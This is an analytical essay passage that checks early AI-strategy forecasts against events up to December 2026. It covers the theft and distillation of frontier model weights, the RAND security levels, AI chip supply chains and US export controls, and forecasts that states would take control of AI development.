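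Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill and money to steal their work. Unless very good security teams stopped the attacks, they thought, someone malicious or careless would be more likely to steal a very powerful system and be the first to use it. Races between developers would also be more likely to become less stable, leaving less time for safety research and testing.

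The second point depends on a footnote's observation that a developer far ahead can spend months on safety checks only if it is confident that nobody will steal the system during them. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and wants to spend six of them on testing. If the risk of theft is 2% a month, it has an 89% chance of finishing the tests with its lead intact. If the risk is 10% a month, the chance is 53%, and the case for waiting is much weaker. In the 2013 racing model with public capabilities, a theft that erases the leader's advantage also removes the leader's reason to be careful.

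Zabel and Muehlhauser also forecast demand for security specialists focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They estimated that about 3 to 15 were needed at the time. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks became much more frequent and sophisticated. Their own organization, Open Philanthropy, had been looking for one such specialist since February 2018 without success, because good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere.

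The field probably passed the first of these numbers in half the forecast time. Jeffrey Ladish was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team in 2022. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that the team had grown to a few dozen and would soon double. One company may therefore have come close to 75 people within about five years. The comparison is loose, because the forecast covered only jobs focused on catastrophic risk, while a company's security staff also protect customer data and office laptops. Nobody seems to have counted the jobs focused on catastrophic risk separately. The forecasts were right about the direction and probably too cautious, although a claim that something is "plausible" is hard to prove wrong.

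### How old is the claim?

In their 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser described their view as common among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, though these people disagreed about the details. Bostrom had already written in *Superintelligence* (2014) that powerful states might acquire foreign AI projects through espionage, theft, bribery or even conquest. The basic claim that states will try to steal AI therefore dates from the early period.

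The argument about lost leads is almost as old. It follows from the racing model of 2013, and Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness applies the same reasoning to publication. The more a leader shares, the smaller its lead and the less it can slow down without being overtaken. Theft has the same effect without the leader's consent. Zabel and Muehlhauser added the practical conclusion that AI safety needed security engineers and that somebody should start training them.

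It was easy to predict that someone would try to steal AI, because spies had stolen the design of the atomic bomb and a technology that states consider decisive will always attract thieves. It was harder to predict who would steal it, what they would take and how, and whether the developers would be ready.

### Five levels of security

In 2022, Ladish and the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim wrote a follow-up that focused on defending AI companies against states. One of Ladish's favourite examples, the F-35 fighter, shows why this is difficult. The United States spent more than $50 billion on intellectual property for the plane and had strong reasons to protect it, but Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the project and used that access to reach others. An AI company likewise depends on many suppliers of software, hardware and computing.

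Two years later, the research organisation RAND published the most detailed treatment, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip the expensive part of AI development. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, whereas running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Ladish's group did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

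The RAND team listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and taking over the building by military force. It then asked experts how feasible each would be for five kinds of attacker, and created a scale of five security levels. It assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it stops becomes realistic.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
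|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, two-step login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, regular outside reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strictly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Limits enforced by hardware, four layers |
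| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

One of the level 4 measures can work even after a hacker has got in. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer can use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At a billion bits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. At a million bits per second, the thief would have to stay hidden for six months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate use.

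RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible", and that developing the missing defences might take about five years. The scale is also less exact than it looks, because the experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about how to stop a state. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the best state hackers.

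### What thieves have taken

The earliest well-known intrusion was modest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' defences, says that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

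Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026. He copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which required no hacking. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, but did not include the weights of a model. Level 3 is supposed to stop employees like Ding, among other attackers.

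The Mythos incident of April 2026 came closer to the scenario Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind. On the day Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its hacking model, a group of unauthorised users also got in, using a contractor's access. They could use the model but did not get a copy of it, so Anthropic could lock them out. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had also misconfigured its website, which revealed the model's existence earlier than intended, and had accidentally published the source code of its programming tool.

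In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), so it was not a theft. But a foreign intelligence service has far more than three people and could use the same tools.

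No state or other intruder is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, and in December 2026 the press still described such a theft as a danger rather than something that had happened. RAND did count one definite case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. These were the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

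This silence is weak evidence that the weights are safe. National security experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and even OpenAI's much smaller breach stayed secret for more than a year. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that one in five such thefts becomes public, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to 44%. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other important secrets, which may be true but has not been confirmed.

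### Copying a model through its answers

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. This is the largest known effort to take capabilities from American AI companies, and it did not require breaking into anything.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, points out that this technique is legitimate and widely used. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The agencies object to companies that secretly distill a competitor's model.

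The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government probably knew about it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which model each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

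This accusation comes from one side in a rivalry, and the companies that supplied some of the evidence would gain from restrictions on their competitors. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar charges in the spring, saying that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Still, some of the evidence is specific. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

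That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic customer could easily reach. RAND had included distillation in its list of attacks in 2024, and one of its level 3 defences limits how many requests a user can make with the same login. The fraudulent accounts show that a determined copier can get around such a limit by spreading requests across many logins.

Distillation differs from the intrusions that Zabel and Muehlhauser feared. A thief with the weights has the model itself and can run it the same day, whereas a distiller needs its own chips and engineers to train an imitation, and has to start again when a better model comes out. The victim can also see every question the distiller asks and close the account. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models might not hold up over time, because American companies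 are getting better at detecting and preventing distillation.

Distillation may even have the opposite effect on safety. In the 2019 argument, a developer would hurry because someone could steal its system during the safety checks. But nobody can distill a model before its developer lets anyone use it, so a developer that fears distillation has a reason to release later, or to fewer customers. The reason to hurry remains if the main danger is theft of weights, because waiting gives the thief more time.

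Distillation can still give powerful AI to careless developers, because the copier decides which safeguards its own model will have. At least one of the six companies, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its best models, so anyone with the hardware to run them could get whatever capabilities they gained from Claude. The size of that gain is unclear, because a model trained partly on another's answers also reflects its developer's own research, data and computing, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much each contributed.

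Events have therefore confirmed the general warning better than the specific one. Foreign competitors persistently targeted the leading American developers, probably with their government's knowledge. It would have counted against the warning if they had shown no interest, or if developers had easily kept them out. But the most visible copying was done through customer accounts, and the best-documented theft was by an employee. The sophisticated state cyberattack central to the 2019 post remains unconfirmed, and there is no public example of a developer cutting its safety checks short because it feared a theft.

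### How much does espionage matter?

Some people who accept that states can break into AI companies doubt that it matters much. They think very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Researchers learn from published papers, from talking to each other and from changing jobs, and a competitor that wants a new method can usually wait a few months until it becomes common knowledge.

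This is a good description of how AI research spread for most of the period since 2012. The open publication of methods and weights has helped Chinese developers more than any known theft. It also suggests a limit on what a stolen model is worth, because open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that anyone will probably be able to download the same hacking abilities within about half a year. Those months can still matter a great deal, especially if the developer was using the time to fix flaws the model had found.

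The objection is weaker for methods that companies keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of new methods helps almost as much as tripling the computing power. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which soon becomes outdated. Stolen methods are most useful to a developer with good engineers and too few chips, and of little use to someone who couldn't train a large model anyway.

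Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because an employee can explain some of the most valuable ideas in a few sentences, while terabytes of weights take time to copy. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated getting ideas through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know everything, but this slows research because researchers need to talk to each other.

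The sceptics and RAND both think that most knowledge leaks through people, but they differ over whether a company should try to stop these leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open which methods deserve protection, and note that wide sharing of general improvements could be good or bad for society. For example, the theft of a method that improves medical AI may hurt only the company that invented it.

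### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews found that both companies lacked sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was "even fully" at level 3, which is itself well below what it takes to stop China.

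The sources for the ratings are anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outside assessor could easily miss defences that a company does not disclose, but it could also miss vulnerabilities.

But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report, where it described sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It wrote that this was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no leading developer did better. A few months earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put the leading companies at roughly level 3. The exact number may be wrong, but nobody involved claims that these companies could reliably keep out a determined major power.

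Progress has been slow. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, so by these estimates they have gained at most about one level in nearly three years. They may have gained less protection than that, because RAND based its levels on what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and AI has since made attackers more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A crime syndicate with a good AI model may now be able to do some of what only states could do in 2024, in which case a company has to improve its defences just to stay at level 3.

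Companies do respond to theft that hurts them. In 2025, OpenAI restricted access to sensitive information and vetted its staff more strictly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says the company sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Ladish thought commercial motives like this could get a company to level 3 and perhaps level 4. He guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. Much of the benefit would also go to people outside the company, since a stolen model could harm people anywhere. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

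## Computing hardware as a point of control

The fifth claim is that governments can steer AI by deciding who gets the hardware. AI chips are easier to control than model weights, which a thief can copy, perhaps without the owner ever noticing. Somebody has to build, ship and plug in each chip, and it can only be in one country at a time. The origin of this claim is harder to date than those of the other five, because most of the well-known early strategists didn't make it.

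### When hardware became a lever

In 2002, Bostrom had doubts about banning technologies, except those that need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify. Nanotechnology would need neither, which was one reason it worried him. He did not say whether AI was more like nuclear weapons or nanotechnology.

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a small team with the right insight could overtake everyone else. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software was the bottleneck, computers would already be plentiful when somebody found the right program, so many copies could run at once. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) models a race to build AI without including hardware. If the right insight or program had been enough to build advanced AI, controlling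 chips would have been pointless, because a hidden team could have succeeded with ordinary computers.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil also considered hardware very important, but they used the falling price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They did not propose controlling who could buy the hardware.

The best early statement of the claim comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen. In a 2012 essay on slowing Moore's law, he argued that emulating human brains would take enormous computing power, which would require ever more advanced chip factories, and that governments could regulate these factories because they are so few and expensive. Although he was thinking about brain emulation, and about slowing everyone down rather than choosing who got ahead, he identified the right part of the supply chain six years before most people in the field paid attention to it.

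Governments recognized without strategists' advice that computers were worth withholding. The US and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In 2015, the US refused to let Intel supply processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest, because it suspected China of using such machines for nuclear weapons research.

The claim took its modern form in 2018. Tim Hwang complained in a paper that March that most analyses of AI's effects on society ignored hardware. In May, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. If progress depended on that much hardware, someone working in a basement could not build advanced AI. By 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University had pointed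 out that the US and a few allies controlled the supply chain for the best AI chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest account of the theory and credited Hwang as one of the first to see the point. When it was published, the US had been restricting AI chips for 16 months. The claim that governments acted on therefore belongs to the second wave and deserves less credit as foresight.

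### Why chips are easier to control than code

Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, so a government that wants to withhold them has to stop people from talking and sending files. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute different.

Computing hardware is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Hardware is also excludable, because owners can stop others from using their chips, and quantifiable, because chips have a known speed. Only a few companies can make the best chips.

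Regulators can write rules that measure computing power exactly, which they could not do for ideas. US export law rates chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. A rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide certain foreign companies with a total score of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

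These advantages mostly disappear once a model exists. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Controls on compute therefore have to work before somebody trains a dangerous model, or at least before its weights get out. They are also of little use against small, specialised models that need few chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

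### From a lithography machine to a data centre

An AI chip begins as a pattern printed with light on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A factory repeats the printing for dozens of layers and cuts the disc into processors. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor in use. The finished chips go into servers in data centres.

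| Stage | Main suppliers | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only commercial supplier |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | Roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, by the usual estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly the whole market, with SK Hynix above half in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most of the capacity for AI chips |
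| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | The largest seller, though Google and Amazon also design their own |

Data centres are less concentrated, but still in few hands. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an estimate that five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and would invest 75% more in 2026. Supplies of memory and chip packaging have lagged behind this demand, so even buyers with the money and permission to buy have to wait.

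Blocking the sale of a lithography machine has a larger effect than blocking the sale of a chip, because the buyer loses every chip the machine would have made over many years. But machines that a country already owns keep working. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has made AI processors for Huawei on older lithography machines, which need more steps and waste more chips.

None of the items in the first four rows of the table is mainly American. The US can still reach them because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and because the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments have broadly gone along with it. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) concludes that no country apart from the US and China can realistically secure every layer of AI production for itself, however much it spends. For now, China can't do so at the leading edge either.

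### The American controls

In October 2022, the US began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment used to make them. The chip rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data exchange on its best chip and legally selling the slower version, the H800, to Chinese customers.

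A year later, the US changed the limits to cover the H800. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade lawyers' summary, adds that the new rule covered controlled chips sold anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. It also mentions a requirement to notify the government about chips just below the limit. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The US blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

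DeepSeek did more than any other case to discredit the controls. In December 2024 the Chinese company released V3, a model close to the best American ones, and reported that the final training run took 2,048 H800s and about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023, so V3 strongly suggests that the first limit was badly designed, but it is only weak evidence that limits can't work. A few months before the release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been.

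American policy then loosened. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January. The rule was a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25%. The H200 does more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review.

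According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November, enough for six clusters of 100,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and in November it said it was no longer shipping them.

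Controlling the supply of chips gives a country less leverage when the buyer refuses them. The Chinese government's decision to refuse American chips suggests that it considers depending on them more dangerous than having fewer of them for a few years. It may also have been bargaining, since it can still let the chips in Hong Kong cross the border at any time.

### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies had two ways around the controls even when the rules were strict. One was to rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. Renting is harder to bar than a sale because the chips never enter China.

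The US closed most of this gap with a rule on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than the 12 million points to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

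The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule followed 18 months of confusion about which requirements still applied. As late as 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

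China also obtained restricted chips through smuggling. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country this way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, compared with the 678,000 AI chips Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Smuggling is hard to measure, so the estimate could be well off, but even a quarter of that many chips would be enough to train a leading model.

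US politicians are asking why officials did not stop more of this trade. House Democrats have requested records on the Commerce Department's handling of a Singapore case involving the company Megaspeed (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

Leaks on this scale qualify the theory without refuting it. Chips turned out to be easy to count once they were in a known data centre, but hard to track on the way there. Barnett similarly thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily, because few factories make them, but would have much more trouble finding chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because nobody keeps honest records of them.

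### How long a barrier lasts

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a developer with 1/*N* of the compute it needs can reach that ability after *h* × log₂(*N*) months. With a halving time of eight months, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs can reach that ability after 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months.

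The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of language models up to 2023. Newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute needed for equal performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Barnett, writing in August 2026, cites estimates of this factor from 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Tenfold barrier lasts | Hundredfold barrier lasts |
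|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.83 times (the 2024 study) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

On the newest range, a tenfold barrier gives a delay of between seven months and two years. A government planning to use that time has no good way of knowing how long it will have. Raising the barrier another tenfold adds only the same delay again.

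Small developers may have to wait longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A developer with few chips would have gained much less from them. If this pattern continues, a small hidden team will stay far behind, while a large Chinese company with a limited supply of chips will gain almost as much as its American rivals.

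The table shows only how long a blocked developer would need to match today's best model with the chips it already has, and the leaders will have better models by then. Suppose the blocked developer always has a tenth of the leader's compute and both use equally good methods. The leader's training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is fifteenfold, and the blocked developer reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where 15^*t* = 10, or about ten months. It then stays about ten months behind for as long as the ratio holds, so restricting compute can preserve a lead even if the blocked developer eventually reaches any given level.

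At the same growth rates, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro corresponds to roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in compute. American companies almost certainly have a larger advantage in chips than that. Smuggled or rented hardware, better methods and distillation could each explain part of the difference. The true lag is also probably longer than 93 days, because American developers keep some models private. Whatever the explanation, people who expected a chip shortage to keep Chinese models years behind were wrong.

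### Did the controls slow China or teach it to do without?

There is good evidence that the US export controls hurt Chinese AI developers. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that their most demanding training still depends on Nvidia, four years after the US began trying to keep its best chips from them. Chinese companies also pay smugglers for chips and rent machines in Malaysia, which they would not do if they could get equally good chips at home. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which gives some idea of how much Chinese companies relied on renting. A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model after training and how long the model can work on each problem, and benchmark scores don't measure either limit.

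On the opposite reading, the US controls gave Chinese chipmakers the protected market they needed. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls and that its Chinese rivals have since become "giants" (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28% (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, which China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes both to Washington's limits and to Beijing's promotion of local chips. In December 2025, the press reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

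Huang would earn billions from looser rules, and his figures prove less than he suggests. If a government forbids a company to sell its best products in a country, the company's share there will fall whether or not local products improve. China had also been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, and set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. But until the controls, companies like Alibaba had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei, and their orders now pay for Huawei's next chip. Some of the substitution would have happened without the controls, though probably more slowly.

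Both readings can be true, because the controls take chips away from Chinese developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. Someone who expects the decisive years of AI development to come before 2030 should care mostly about the shortage, while someone who expects them in the 2040s should worry more about having created a competitor. The disagreement over chip policy is therefore partly about when advanced AI will arrive, though few of the politicians involved describe it that way.

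Governments have been able to withhold hardware, though imperfectly and for a limited time. The claim would have failed if leading models had needed only ordinary computers, or if China had replaced the restricted chips within a year. However, governments have used this control mainly against a rival, and only a little for the safety purposes that Sastry and colleagues had in mind, such as seeing who is training large models and stopping reckless projects.

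These two uses can conflict. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes how governments could halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. They would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, and let rival states verify compliance. This plan depends on a chip supply chain with very few factories. Export controls give China a reason to build a second supply chain, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

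## States as central actors in advanced AI

The sixth claim is that states would intervene in AI development generally, through chip controls and other means. Stated this broadly, the claim is nearly worthless as a forecast, because states get involved in almost every important technology. It could easily prove wrong only if it specified the role the state would play.

| Role | What the state does | An earlier example |
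|---|---|---|
| Funder | Pays for research | The ARPANET, from which the internet grew |
| Customer | Buys what companies make | Electricity |
| Gatekeeper | Decides who may sell or use a product | American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s |
| Owner | Runs the development itself | The Manhattan Project |

Several early writers made the daring prediction that states would own advanced AI. Predicting only that armies would buy it would have taken no foresight, since armies buy all sorts of software.

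### The early predictions

By 2009, some people wanted regulation to slow AI down, while others argued that regulation would fail because countries compete, citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009).

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why states would want to control advanced AI. They thought the main attraction was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and technology advances far faster than before. Weapons such as drones were a weaker attraction, since a country with slightly worse drones can still deter attackers with nuclear weapons. But if research ran 20 times faster than usual (an invented figure), a country three months ahead would have a lead worth five years of normal progress, which might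 let it safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A state that feared or wanted this would have strong reasons to push research forward and keep any such system under government control, and might even launch an "AI Manhattan Project".

*Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom supposes that prestigious scientists come to see a substantial chance of superintelligence arriving soon. Intelligence agencies would then probably start watching the people working on it. A project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and governments might regulate or outlaw civilian work. Bostrom thought AI research would be harder to monitor than work that needs expensive equipment, because it could be done on a personal computer. But he also thought that agencies could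 identify most of the capable researchers without too much difficulty, and that they might be able to keep track of the leading project by watching a few of the best-funded ones.

Paul Christiano discussed confiscation in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He thought that if a firm came to dominate the economy through AI, governments were more likely to confiscate its assets by force than to let it steal everyone else's. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate the AI project from Google or Facebook. The exceptions he saw were if AI arrived too suddenly, or if its developers stayed hidden or moved to a country out of reach. He also thought the government and Google might form a close partnership instead. Tomasik kept revising the essay until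 February 2016, so the prediction about confiscation may be later than 2013.

### Predictions made after states had moved

The US government published a research plan for AI in October 2016. China followed in July 2017 with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) already treated AI as an area of strategic competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) notes that the US defence strategy of January 2018 named AI as a key technology.

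Two well-known works of the second wave appeared during this period. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's Harvard study, also called "Artificial Intelligence and National Security", came out in July 2017, the same month as China's plan, and compared AI's potential importance to that of nuclear weapons and aircraft. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda that he had first drafted that month. Both helped people think about what states might do next, but by then it was already clear that states cared about AI.

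China's plan is better evidence for the mechanism than either of them. *The Future of Destruction*, from the US defence information centre HDIAC, quotes the plan's observation that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. Fear of falling behind seems to have helped draw China in, as Shulman and Armstrong expected, but no intelligence explosion was in sight.

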